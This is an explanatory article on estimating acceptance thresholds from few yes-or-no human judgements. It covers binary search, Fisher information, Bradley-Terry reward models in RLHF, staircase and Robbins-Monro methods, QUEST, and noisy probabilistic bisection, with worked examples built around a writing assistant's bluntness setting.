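# Finding a reward or preference threshold with few yes-or-no human judgements

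## What it means to find a threshold from yes-or-no answers

Finding a threshold means locating the point on a scale where a person's answer to a yes-or-no question changes. Psychologists have measured thresholds of perception, such as the faintest light a person can see, since the work of the German physicist Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century. Designers of AI systems need thresholds to determine how strong or risky a behaviour can be before people reject it, or how good it must be before they accept it. Every answer takes somebody's time, so much of the research concerns how few answers are enough. The main way to reduce the number is to choose each question based on the earlier answers.

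The designer of a writing assistant that criticises drafts can set the bluntness of its criticism anywhere from 1 (wrapped in praise) to 1,000 (curt dismissal). The designer wants to know how blunt the criticism can get before a particular user calls it rude, so they show the user a piece of criticism at some setting and ask, "Is this acceptable?" The settings form the scale, and each question is a query. If the user accepts everything up to 637 and rejects everything from 638 upwards, the threshold lies between the two.

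Real users are less tidy. A remark at setting 630 may pass on one day and sting on the next, so at each setting the user has some probability of saying "yes". That probability, as a function of position on the scale, is the response curve; psychologists call it the psychometric function. Here it starts near 1 at the mild end and falls towards 0 at the harsh end. A common model for it is the logistic curve:

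P(yes at setting x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − θ) / s))

The parameter θ marks the setting where the user says "yes" half the time, and s controls how gradual the change is. Because the change is gradual, the threshold is defined only once someone picks a target level, meaning a probability of "yes". The usual choice is 50%, by convention. A designer who wants to offend users only rarely might pick 90%. With θ at 638 and s at 20, the 90% threshold is about 594, which is about 44 settings milder than the same user's 50% threshold.

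The scale can be a dial that a designer built or a score for how good a response is, such as the reward discussed below.

### Binary search with reliable answers

Suppose the user always gives the same answer to the same setting. The first rejected setting can then be any of 1,001 positions, counting the case where the user accepts all 1,000 settings. The designer asks about 500 and gets a "yes", which rules out every position up to 500 and leaves 501. The user says "no" to 750, which leaves 250. The user then accepts 625, rejects 688, 657 and 641, accepts 633 and 637, and rejects 639 and 638. After these ten questions, 638 is the only candidate left.

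No method can guarantee the result with nine questions, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 cases. Doubling the scale to 2,000 settings would take one more question. A designer who worked upwards from setting 1 until the first refusal would need 638 questions for this user, and about 500 on average if the threshold could be anywhere. Ten questions at evenly spaced settings, fixed in advance, would narrow the threshold only to a range of about 90 settings. Locating the threshold to within a fraction ε of the scale takes about log₂(1/ε) questions if each is chosen using the earlier answers, and roughly 1/ε if the questions are on a fixed grid.

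The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of a "yes" only falls, or only rises, along the scale. A user who hears sarcasm in the most effusive praise, and rejects that too, has a second crossing at the mild end. The search above would find the upper crossing, and its ten answers would contain no sign of the lower one. The second assumption is that answers are reliable. After one mistaken "no" at 500, the search would settle on 500 and never return to the upper half.

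Binary search is a simple case of active learning, in which the learner uses earlier answers to choose each query. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts active learning with batch learning, where the labelled data is fixed beforehand. Passive learning is the wider term for any method in which the queries are set in advance, whether they are evenly spaced or drawn at random.

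An active method has to keep track of what remains uncertain. One common way is to maintain a posterior, the probability distribution over where the threshold lies given the answers so far. In the ten-question search, the posterior is flat over the remaining candidates and zero elsewhere, and each answer rules out half of them. The other common way, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, is to train several models on the same answers and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The simplest methods then query wherever the predictions vary most.

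The saving in practice is harder to estimate. The slides for Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* say well-chosen comparisons save 80% of annotation cost, but they cite no study for the figure. Any single figure is unlikely to hold across problems. The search above saves 98% compared with an upward sweep, but it would save much less if the user answered erratically.

### Acceptability labels and comparisons

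A person can give a response an acceptability label by judging it on its own, or make a comparison by picking the better of two responses. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, include both among the ordinary ways people express preferences. Each query has two possible answers, so it can yield at most one bit of information.

A person judging a response on its own has nothing to compare it with and must keep their own standard steady from one query to the next. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons reduce bias and inconsistency. They also note that each comparison carries little information, and that a model trained on comparisons may attribute reward to features unrelated to it.

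An acceptability label contains information about a person's standard for saying "yes" that a comparison lacks, as an old observation from the study of vision shows. When people are shown an extremely dim light and asked whether they saw it, some will truthfully say "no" every time. The same people may do far better than chance when asked whether the light was at the top or the bottom of the screen. The first answer depends on how sure a person wants to be before saying "yes", and the second depends on this much less. That personal standard is a nuisance to someone measuring eyesight, but it is what the designer of the writing assistant wants to measure.

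Engineers sometimes convert yes-or-no judgements of single items into pairwise comparisons. *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, a set of course slides (O'Connor, 2025), describes pairing an accepted response with a rejected one and treating the accepted one as preferred. The pair keeps the order of the two responses but loses the information that the threshold of acceptability lay between them.

Some queries can draw more information from a person than a yes-or-no question. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Labels* that using experts only to supply labels limits the information they can pass on, and develop methods in which people rank several items or select an exemplar. A full ranking of five items has 120 possible outcomes, so it can provide just under seven bits at most. Ranking also takes more thought than answering yes or no, so a fair comparison has to count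 a person's effort as well as the number of queries.

### RLHF and the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system against a reward learned from human judgements, usually comparisons, instead of one written by a programmer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers the stages from instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, through training a reward model, to optimising the language model itself.

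For example, O'Connor reproduces the published method for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. Labellers first wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. Labellers then indicated which of several outputs they preferred for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, to predict those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses scored higher. The second and third steps can be repeated, with labellers comparing outputs from the improved policy. Jurafsky and Martin note that a ranking gives one comparison for every pair of outputs, so ranking four outputs gives six comparisons.

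To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs some account of how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training searches for rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model puts A ahead by 2, a labeller who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 2.13, which pushes the two rewards closer together. The formula uses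 only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change the probabilities. This is one reason why comparisons alone do not determine which responses are acceptable.

The logistic curve for the writing assistant has the same form. Its probability of "yes" depends on θ − x, the user's threshold minus the bluntness of the criticism. Mathematically, an acceptability label is therefore a comparison in which the person's fixed threshold takes the place of response B.

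### How much information one answer carries

Because the two formulas match, one calculation covers both kinds of query. Fisher information measures how much one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of a parameter. The definition in Stanford's slides is the expected value of the negative second derivative of the log-probability of the answer:

I(θ) = E[ −∂²/∂θ² log P(answer | θ) ]

For the logistic curve the working is short. Measure bluntness in units of s, and write p for the probability of "yes". As θ rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The first derivative of the log-probability is then 1 − p after a "yes" and −p after a "no". Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) in both cases, so

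I(θ) = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Fisher information adds up over independent answers. The variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be less than one divided by the total information, a standard result in statistics called the Cramér-Rao bound. The table applies this bound to a designer who already knows s and wants to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.2s, which is four settings if s is 20.

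| Probability of "yes" at the setting queried | Fisher information per answer | Answers needed, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2,525 |

An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no is informative only if p changes with θ. A user who answered at random at every setting would give p = 0.5 everywhere and reveal no threshold. For any response curve, the Fisher information is the squared rate at which p changes with θ, divided by p(1 − p), the variance of the answer. Answers are noisiest in the middle of a logistic curve, but the curve is also steepest there, and the steepness has the larger effect, so the information is highest in the middle. In the original units of the scale, the information is p(1 − p)/s², so a wider curve (larger s) gives less information at every value of p, and doubling s quadruples the number of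 answers needed for the same precision.

Placing a query at the threshold requires already knowing where the threshold is. The rule in Stanford's slides is to query where p(1 − p) is largest according to the current estimate, update the estimate, and repeat, so that the queries end up close to the user's actual threshold.

The ten-question search needed far fewer answers because only the designer was in doubt. The user knew the answer every time, so each answer halved the range. Near the threshold of a gradual curve, the user is in doubt as well, and the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Stanford's slides also describe a selection rule that accounts for both kinds of doubt by favouring queries where the model is uncertain and the person can still answer clearly.

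### Learning a reward function and locating one point on it

Papers on human feedback often have one of two goals, and readers can easily apply a result meant for one goal to the other by accident.

The first goal is to learn a whole reward function, which has to order any two responses correctly for every prompt the system may receive. The number of unknowns grows with the number of features the model uses. For one method of choosing comparisons for language models, Stanford's slides give an error of order d/√n after n comparisons, where d is the number of dimensions that matter in the model's features. The second goal is to locate a single unknown point, such as θ for one user on one scale. When people answer reliably, the error can halve with every question.

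Good queries for locating a threshold can be poor queries for learning a preference ranking, and vice versa. Someone locating the writing assistant's threshold will put nearly every query close to 638 and learn nothing about whether the user prefers criticism at 200 to criticism at 400. A reward model might rank every pair of drafts correctly and still not show where this user starts to call criticism rude.

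Projects with different goals can use the same kind of query. Stanford's slides, for example, include a case where comparisons locate a single point. A doctor choosing a diagnostic classifier must weigh missed diseases against false alarms, and the doctor's unknown weights for the two reduce to one angle. A binary search based on which of two classifiers the doctor prefers finds this angle to within ε in a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for general estimation in two dimensions. The angle corresponds to a cutoff on the probability of disease. If catching a sick patient counts four times as much as correctly clearing a healthy one, the best classifier flags anyone whose probability of disease is at least one in five.

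## Staircase tests and stochastic approximation, 1948 to 1983

Between the 1940s and 1983, researchers who tested explosives, poisons and hearing developed threshold-finding methods in which later answers can make up for misleading earlier ones. Binary search was of little use to them because one misleading answer permanently confines it to the wrong half of the scale.

### The up-and-down test

An explosives tester drops a weight on a small sample and records whether the sample explodes. A higher drop makes an explosion more likely, but samples differ, so the same drop sets off only some of them. In 1948 the statisticians Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published a procedure for choosing each drop height. The tester lowers the next drop by one step after an explosion (a "yes") and raises it by one step after a "no".

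Suppose that half of all samples explode at 52 cm, that the response curve is logistic with s = 3 cm, and that the tester starts at 70 cm and moves in steps of 5 cm. Ten trials might go like this:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Explosion? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

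From the fourth trial on, every drop is between 45 and 55 cm. The explosion on trial 7 was bad luck, since only about a third of samples explode at 50 cm. A binary search would then have ruled out every height above 50 cm, including the correct one. In the staircase test, the explosion led to just one drop at 45 cm, and two "no" answers brought the height back up.

The drop heights cluster around the 50% point because the rule tends to lower the height when it is above that point and raise it when it is below. At 60 cm about 94% of samples explode, so the next drop is on average more than 4 cm lower. At 45 cm only 9% explode, so the next drop is on average more than 4 cm higher. If d is the step and p the probability of a "yes", the expected change in height is d(1 − 2p), which is zero only at p = 0.5.

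The last height is a poor estimate of the threshold, because the steps never get smaller. Dixon and Mood discarded the first trials, which approach the threshold from the starting height, then averaged the heights that got the rarer answer and corrected that average by half a step. From trial 4 onwards, the heights of the three "no" answers average 48.3 cm, and adding half a step gives 50.8 cm. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, favours a simpler estimate, the average of the heights at which the direction reversed. Those heights are 50, 55, 45 and 55 cm, which average 51.3 cm. Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals. He reports that in experiments of fewer than 30 trials this average was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood, provided the response curve was reasonably symmetric.

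The method of limits, an older procedure, also moved in steps but stopped at the first change of answer. Most of its queries were far from the threshold, and its estimate depended on the starting level. The up-and-down test continues after that change, so most of its queries are near the 50% point.

The step size still matters, because steps that are too small waste queries before reaching the threshold, and steps that are too large jump back and forth across it. The usual advice in explosives testing is to make the step close to the standard deviation of the response curve, which is 5.4 cm in the example. *Improved Sensitivity Testing of Explosives Using Transformed Up-Down Methods* points out that testers do not usually check afterwards whether the step was close to this value.

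People being tested can also notice the rule. A listener who realises that each "yes" makes the next sound fainter may let that influence their answers. To counter this, Levitt recommends running two staircases at once and picking at random which one supplies the next query. Interleaving can also show whether one answer affects the next. For one person listening for a faint tone, the 50% point after a "yes" differed by about 1 decibel from the 50% point after a "no".

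### Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps

With fixed steps, the queries keep scattering around the threshold however long the test runs. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a rule under which the level itself converges to the threshold:

x(n+1) = x(n) − (c/n)(y(n) − target level)

Here x(n) is the level of query n, y(n) is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and c is a constant that the experimenter chooses. With a target of 50% and c = 12 cm, the first answer moves the level by 6 cm, the second by 3 cm and the third by 2 cm.

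The target can be any probability. For a target of 90%, a "yes" lowers the level by 0.1c/n and a "no" raises it by 0.9c/n, so the moves cancel when there are nine "yes" answers for every "no". For the writing assistant, where blunter criticism makes a "yes" less likely, the minus sign after x(n) becomes a plus.

The steps must shrink because every answer near the threshold is partly random. Each answer adds a random error to the level, with a variance proportional to the square of the step. If the squared steps have a finite sum, the total variance is also finite and the level can settle. Steps of c/n meet this condition, unlike fixed steps.

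Steps that shrink too fast stop the search early. If c/n were replaced by 12, 6, 3 and so on, halving each time, the level could move a total of at most 12 cm at a 50% target. A tester who started at 70 cm could not get below 58 cm, even with unlimited samples. The steps must therefore add up to infinity, as c/n does, so that the level can recover from any starting point and any run of misleading answers.

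Robbins and Monro's proof requires only that the response curve never falls as the level rises and that it has some upward slope at the threshold. They did not claim that their rule was efficient, and their paper gives no convergence rate. Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, worked out how large the errors are and showed that, under a further assumption, their distribution approaches a normal curve. With steps of c/n and a large enough c, the typical error falls as 1/√n.

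The best choice of c is 1/b, where b is the slope of the response curve at the threshold. The variance after n answers is then approximately

target level × (1 − target level) / (n b²)

*Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) describes how researchers judge other methods against this figure. For a logistic curve and a 50% target, b is 1/(4s). The variance for a logistic curve equals the Cramér-Rao bound used for the earlier table, whatever the target. In long runs, the rule therefore does as well as a method that is given the curve's exact shape and puts every query at the threshold.

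However, the experimenter needs to know the slope to choose c, and making c too small is much worse than making it too large. According to Levitt, a first step twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the best size reduces it by close to 100%. Those are long-run figures, but the same asymmetry appears early in the explosives example, where the best c is 12 cm. Even if every sample explodes, getting from 70 to 55 cm takes 7 drops with c = 12 and 83 with c = 6, but only 2 with c = 24. Levitt advises choosing the larger step when in doubt.

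He also gives a shortcut for experimenters who do not want to change the step after every answer. They can halve the step just once, after the third run in one direction. This works nearly as well if they know the curve's standard deviation to within a factor of two and its midpoint to within two standard deviations.

### Transformed staircases

In many hearing tests the listener has to say which of two intervals contained a tone. Guessing is right half the time, so a listener who answers 50% correctly may not hear the tone at all. Psychologists needed a staircase that settled at a higher percentage of correct answers but was still simple enough to run by hand.

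One solution is to require two "yes" answers in a row, or two correct answers, before going down, while a single "no" is enough to go up. If p is the probability of a "yes" at the current level, the chance that the next move is down is p × p. The next move is up if the first answer is "no", or if the first is "yes" and the second is "no":

(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

The staircase settles at the level where upward and downward moves are equally likely, so p² = 1/2 and p ≈ 0.707. It moves up more often than down below that level, and down more often than up above it.

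A staircase that requires three "yes" answers in a row settles at 79.4%, and one that requires four settles at 84.1%. Levitt's table also includes mirror-image rules that settle at 29.3% and 15.9%. The designer of the writing assistant would make the criticism blunter after two acceptances in a row and milder after any refusal. For the user whose 50% threshold is 638, this staircase settles at about 620.

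Stricter targets need more answers per move. The two-"yes" rule averages 1.7 answers per move at its settling point. A designer who wants 90% acceptance would need to require seven "yes" answers in a row (which gives 90.6%) and would use about 5.3 answers per move.

A pair of transformed staircases can also measure the spread of the response curve, or how gradually it rises. Levitt asked five listeners whether a voice in their headphones came from the left or the right, while he varied the delay between the ears. One pair of staircases aimed at the 70.7% and 29.3% points of the curve, and another at the 84.1% and 15.9% points. The two pairs gave nearly the same average spread, 13.9 and 13.5 microseconds, but the wider pair had about 30% less error variance for the same number of trials. Queries at the midpoint are best for locating a threshold but give almost no information about the spread.

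### Dose-finding

Toxicologists and doctors face almost the same problem when they look for the dose at which a given share of animals or patients react. The classic target in toxicology is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. The up-and-down test suits this work because it needs few animals. *The up-and-down method for small samples* (Dixon, 1965) tabulates LD50 estimates for every sequence of outcomes at nominal sample sizes up to six. The mean squared error of these estimates depends little on the starting dose or the spacing between doses.

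Early clinical trials of a new drug often aim for a dose that causes a toxic reaction in 20% or 30% of patients, because a 50% target would harm too many people. A doctor can raise the dose after two patients in a row have no reaction and lower it after any reaction. By the same algebra as before, the doses settle around the level where 29.3% of patients react. If the doctor waits for three patients in a row before raising the dose, the figure is 20.6%.

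Each animal or patient usually contributes one answer, so the response curve describes how a population varies. In the writing assistant example, it describes how one user's answers vary from day to day. Robbins and Monro's proof covers both cases. It also allows collecting several answers at the same level before each move and using their average in place of y(n), which helps when outcomes take weeks to appear.

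### QUEST

The staircases choose each level from only the last few answers. *QUEST* (Watson and Pelli, 1983) uses every answer so far. The experimenter assumes a shape for the response curve and gives each possible threshold a starting probability, called the prior. After each answer, the program updates these probabilities to form a posterior, multiplying each threshold's probability by the probability of that answer if that threshold were correct. It places each query at the currently most probable threshold.

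A small version for the writing assistant has five candidate thresholds and a logistic curve with s = 20. The first query is at 638, and the user says "no":

| Candidate threshold | Prior | Chance of "no" at 638 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 10% | 88% | 18% |
| 618 | 25% | 73% | 37% |
| 638 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 658 | 25% | 27% | 13% |
| 678 | 10% | 12% | 2% |

The next query is at 618. If the user says "yes", 638 becomes the most probable candidate again, at 37%. No answer rules a candidate out, so the search can recover from a misleading answer. The experimenter does not choose a step size, because the moves get smaller as the posterior narrows.

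*Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (King-Smith, Grigsby, Vingrys and colleagues, 1994) sets out the three assumptions behind QUEST: the response curve has the same shape on a logarithmic scale of intensity whatever the threshold, the threshold stays the same from trial to trial, and the answers are independent. Watson and Pelli used a bell-shaped prior and a Weibull curve, an S-shaped curve common in vision research, with allowances for false "yes" answers and lapses of attention.

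The lapse allowance limits the effect of pressing the wrong button. If a user's threshold is 638, the logistic curve gives a "no" at setting 500 a probability of about 0.001. A 1% lapse rate raises that to about 0.011, so a mistaken "no" lowers the probability of the true threshold far less.

King-Smith and colleagues found that placing each query at the mean of the posterior gave smaller errors than placing it at the peak. They calculated the outcome of every possible sequence of up to 20 answers, using a prior based on 18,944 measured contrast thresholds. The typical error was a factor of 5.6 before any answers. After eight yes-or-no answers, it was a factor of 1.29 with queries at the mean and 1.42 with queries at the peak. The complete 1983 procedure, which removed the prior before making the final estimate, had a typical error of a factor of 1.77. These errors are best cases because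 the simulated person followed the assumed curve exactly. The peak and the mean differed because the prior was lopsided. The documentation for Psychtoolbox's *Quest*, a software version for vision experiments, lists the peak as the 1983 recommendation and the mean as a later one.

Assuming the wrong curve can do lasting harm, and a curve that is too steep is riskier than one that is too gradual. Suppose the designer assumes s = 10 for a user whose s is really 20, which makes the assumed curve twice as steep as the real one. Once the queries are close to the threshold and the prior has little influence, each answer moves the posterior's peak by about (y(n) − 1/2)/(n × assumed slope). Apart from the sign, this is Robbins and Monro's update with c set by the assumed slope, so the mistake has the same effect as halving c. The posterior also becomes too narrow, implying a standard error of about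 2 settings after 100 answers when the smallest achievable is 4.

### Which method to use

| Method | What the experimenter must assume | Target level | Costliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down test | The curve only rises or only falls | 50% | Step size far from the curve's spread |
| Transformed staircase | The same | A few fixed values, such as 70.7% | The same, with more answers per move |
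| Robbins-Monro | The same, plus some slope at the threshold | Any | c too small |
| QUEST | The curve's whole shape, apart from its position | Any | Assumed curve too steep |

QUEST has the clearest advantage when the experimenter can collect only ten or twenty answers and has a good prior. The advantage is smaller in longer tests. Levitt estimated that a well-designed up-and-down procedure comes within about 30% of the precision available if every query were exactly at the target. He also argued that a false assumption makes a staircase less efficient but does not invalidate its result. A staircase is therefore the safer choice for a kind of judgement nobody has measured before, such as when criticism becomes rude. Probabilistic bisection, a noisy form of binary search, also maintains a posterior but can work without a full response curve.

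An experimenter can also combine the methods. Treutwein treats where to place queries, when to stop and how to compute the final estimate as separate choices. The designer of the writing assistant could use a staircase to choose the questions, keep all the answers, and fit a response curve to them afterwards. Levitt warns, however, that no later analysis can make up for queries in the wrong place.

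## Binary search when any answer may be wrong

The simplest model of unreliable answers needs only the probability of a mistake, whereas QUEST needs a whole response curve. In this fixed-error model, each answer places the threshold above or below some point, and is wrong with the same probability wherever that point is. Errors are also independent, so one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. This section mostly uses an error rate of 20%.

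For the writing assistant, a "yes" means that the threshold is above the setting queried. A user with a threshold of 638 would accept every milder setting 80% of the time and every harsher one 20% of the time. The response curve drops from 80% to 20% at 638, so any target acceptance rate between those two gives the same threshold. There is no 90% threshold, because this user accepts no setting that often. Few people judge like this, because most make more mistakes near their threshold than far from it. The model fits some problems better, such as finding the edge of an object in an image, where brightness changes suddenly.

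### How one error ruins ordinary binary search

After a mistaken "no" at 500, binary search never returns to the upper half. The user then accepts most of the milder settings, which is evidence that the first answer was wrong, but binary search doesn't use it.

On a scale with 1,000 possible positions, binary search needs ten answers, and all of them must be correct. If each answer is 80% reliable, the chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On a continuous scale the search never ends, so a wrong answer is certain eventually. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson therefore conclude in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that ordinary bisection "will fail almost surely".

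The obvious fix is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. When each question is asked 15 times, the majority is wrong 0.42% of the time, and all ten majorities are right 96% of the time. With 13 times, all ten are right only 93% of the time. Binary search therefore needs 150 queries to reach 95% confidence if every question is asked the same number of times.

Many of those repeats are unnecessary, because if the first five answers are all "yes", another ten are unlikely to change the result. The designer could instead repeat a question until one answer leads the other by four. Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 4 (80% to 20%), so a lead of four gives odds of 256 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 6.6 answers on average. The whole search then takes about 66 queries on average and is still right 96% of the time.

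Both schemes rely heavily on errors being independent. A user who sees the same criticism seven times will probably remember their first reply and repeat it, even if it was wrong.

### Horstein's probabilistic bisection

In 1963 the engineer Michael Horstein described a method that uses every answer and never rules out any part of the scale. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) describes the communication problem he was working on. A sender wants to transmit a number over a line that corrupts some of the bits, and can see which bits arrived. The sender tracks the receiver's posterior for the number and always transmits whether the number is above or below the median of that posterior. In a threshold search, the person answering is the sender and the threshold is the number.

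The method is now called probabilistic bisection. It starts with a prior over the scale and repeats three steps:

1. Query the median of the posterior, the point with half the probability on each side.
2. Multiply the density on the side indicated by the answer by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.
3. Multiply the density on the other side by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The total probability stays at 1 because each side held half of it before the answer. If the answers were fully reliable, the factors would be 2 and 0, and the method would be ordinary binary search.

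On a scale from 0 to 1 with a flat prior, the first query is at 0.5. If the answer is "above", the density becomes 0.4 below 0.5 and 1.6 above it, so the lower half holds 20% of the probability. The next query goes at the median, which is the point above 0.5 where another 30% has accumulated. At a density of 1.6, that takes 0.1875 of the scale, so the second query is at 0.6875. If the answer there is "below", the same calculation puts the third query at about 0.570. The table shows the densities after each answer, including a third answer of "below".

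| | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.570 | 0.570 to 0.6875 | 0.6875 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After "above" at 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After "below" at 0.6875 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| After "below" at 0.570 | 1.02 | 4.10 | 1.02 | 0.26 |

The lower half now holds slightly more than half of the probability, and the fourth query is at 0.488. If the first answer was a mistake, two correct answers brought the search back to the correct half. The same correction works in the opposite direction for the writing assistant. After a mistaken "no" at 500, the designer would ask about 312 and 430, get two acceptances, and then ask about 512.

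Recovery can take much longer when answers are less reliable. Waeber and colleagues plot a simulated run with 65% reliability in which the first two answers were both wrong. The queries climbed from 0.5 to 0.704, then fell too far and were at 0.200 after 20 answers. They were at 0.375 after 100 answers and 0.373 after 150.

The median is the most informative place to query because the two answers are equally likely there, given the posterior. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* cites a proof that, when both kinds of error are equally likely, querying the median gives the largest expected reduction at each step in the posterior's entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is.

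### The information limit

The same reasoning gives a limit on how fast any method can work. An answer that is equally likely to be "above" or "below" has an entropy of 1 bit. Some of that comes from the person's mistakes and carries no information about the threshold. If q is the probability of a mistake, this wasted part is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the two terms are 0.464 and 0.258, so H is 0.722. One answer can therefore provide at most 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the threshold on average. Information theorists call C = 1 − H(q) the capacity of the channel.

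Picking out one of 1,000 positions takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. At 80% reliability, each answer gives 0.278 bits, so the search takes about 36 queries, compared with ten when answers are fully reliable. Doubling the number of positions adds about 3.6 queries instead of one.

The figure of 36 is only the leading term, the part that dominates on very long scales, and it leaves out the extra queries the designer needs to be confident in the result. It is also not a strict minimum for the average number of queries when a method is allowed to fail 5% of the time. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a method that gives up before the first query in nearly 5% of cases, which lowers the average by nearly 5%. The paper's lower bound accounts for this and implies that, for 1,000 positions, 80% reliability and 95% confidence, no method can average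 fewer than about 31 queries.

### The Burnashev-Zigangirov algorithm

Horstein's method is easy to run but hard to analyse. In 1974 Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov published a version for which they could prove how quickly the error falls. One change, described by Castro and Nowak in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, is to divide the scale into equal cells and query only the boundaries between them. The posterior median usually falls inside a cell, so the algorithm picks at random between that cell's two boundaries, with probabilities that depend on how far each is from splitting the posterior in half.

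The second change is to update the posterior as if the answers were less reliable than they are. For answers that are 80% reliable, the best assumed figure for the proof is two thirds. The reason becomes clear from following w, the posterior probability of the correct cell. Suppose a query splits the posterior in half. If the assumed reliability is two thirds, a correct answer multiplies w by 4/3 and a wrong one multiplies it by 2/3. The average of 1/w is therefore multiplied by

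0.8/(4/3) + 0.2/(2/3) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

If the assumed reliability were the true 80%, the factor would be 0.8/1.6 + 0.2/0.4 = 1, and the argument would prove nothing. w would still grow in most runs, but in a few unlucky ones it would become so small that the average of 1/w would never fall.

With the lower figure, the odds against the correct cell, (1 − w)/w, also fall by at least 10% per query on average. With 1,000 cells they start at 999 to 1. The final estimate can be in the wrong cell only if the odds are still at least 1 to 1, so after n queries

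P(wrong cell) ≤ 999 × 0.9ⁿ

This drops below 5% at n = 94. The guarantee holds wherever the threshold is, and the designer can fix the number of queries in advance.

A version that stops as soon as it is confident enough needs fewer queries on average. Gretta and Price give the 1974 bound for N positions and a failure probability of δ:

average queries ≤ (log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − q)/q)) / C

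The first term accounts for locating the threshold and the second for reaching the required confidence. The third allows for the last answer, which can raise the posterior above the level needed to stop. For the running example, the bound is (9.97 + 4.32 + 2)/0.278, or about 59 queries. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds about eight queries.

| Reliability of answers | Bits per answer | Leading term for 1,000 positions | 1974 bound on the average, at 95% confidence |
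|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.714 | 14 | 26 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 19 | 33 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 36 | 59 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 84 | 131 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 343 | 512 |

Halving the advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, as the rows for 70% and 60% show. A designer may therefore gain more from making the question clearer than from a better search method, since raising reliability from 70% to 80% saves more than half of the queries.

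The bound of 59 queries is an average, while the 150 queries of repeated binary search are a fixed number, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. The next table lists average and fixed numbers separately, for 1,000 positions and 80% reliability.

| Method | Number of queries | Chance of the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search, each question asked once | 10 | 11% |
| Binary search, each question asked 15 times | 150, fixed | 96% |
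| Binary search, repeating until one answer leads by four | 66 on average | 96% |
| Burnashev-Zigangirov, number of queries fixed in advance | 94, fixed | at least 95% |
| Burnashev-Zigangirov, stopping when confident | at most 59 on average | at least 95% |

Most of the reduction from 150 queries to 59 comes from stopping when the evidence is clear. Ordinary binary search with a good stopping rule gets within about seven queries of the 1974 bound on a scale of this length. Using a posterior also prevents a mistake at one stage from ruining the rest of the search, and lets the designer stop at any point with an estimate of the threshold.

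Both kinds of search are much faster than passive learning on long scales. Castro and Nowak show that, if answers are 80% reliable, the Burnashev-Zigangirov algorithm with a suitable grid has an average error of at most 2 × 0.9^(n/2) of the scale after n queries. This bound is about 1% after 100 queries and 0.005% after 200. The best passive error falls only in proportion to 1/n, so going from 100 to 200 queries halves it. Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025) report in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited* that Robbins and Monro's rule does no better than 1/n when the response curve jumps at the threshold. Their method, a bisection that tests each point until the evidence is strong enough, converges exponentially in that case.

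Uriel Feige and colleagues reached a similar result in 1994 by arranging the possible positions in a search tree and letting the search back up when further queries suggested it had taken a wrong branch. The number of queries grows with log N, as it should, but with a large constant. In 2008, Michael Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim essentially rediscovered the 1974 algorithm. According to Gretta and Price, their proof contained mistakes, which Dariusz Dereniowski and two colleagues corrected in 2021.

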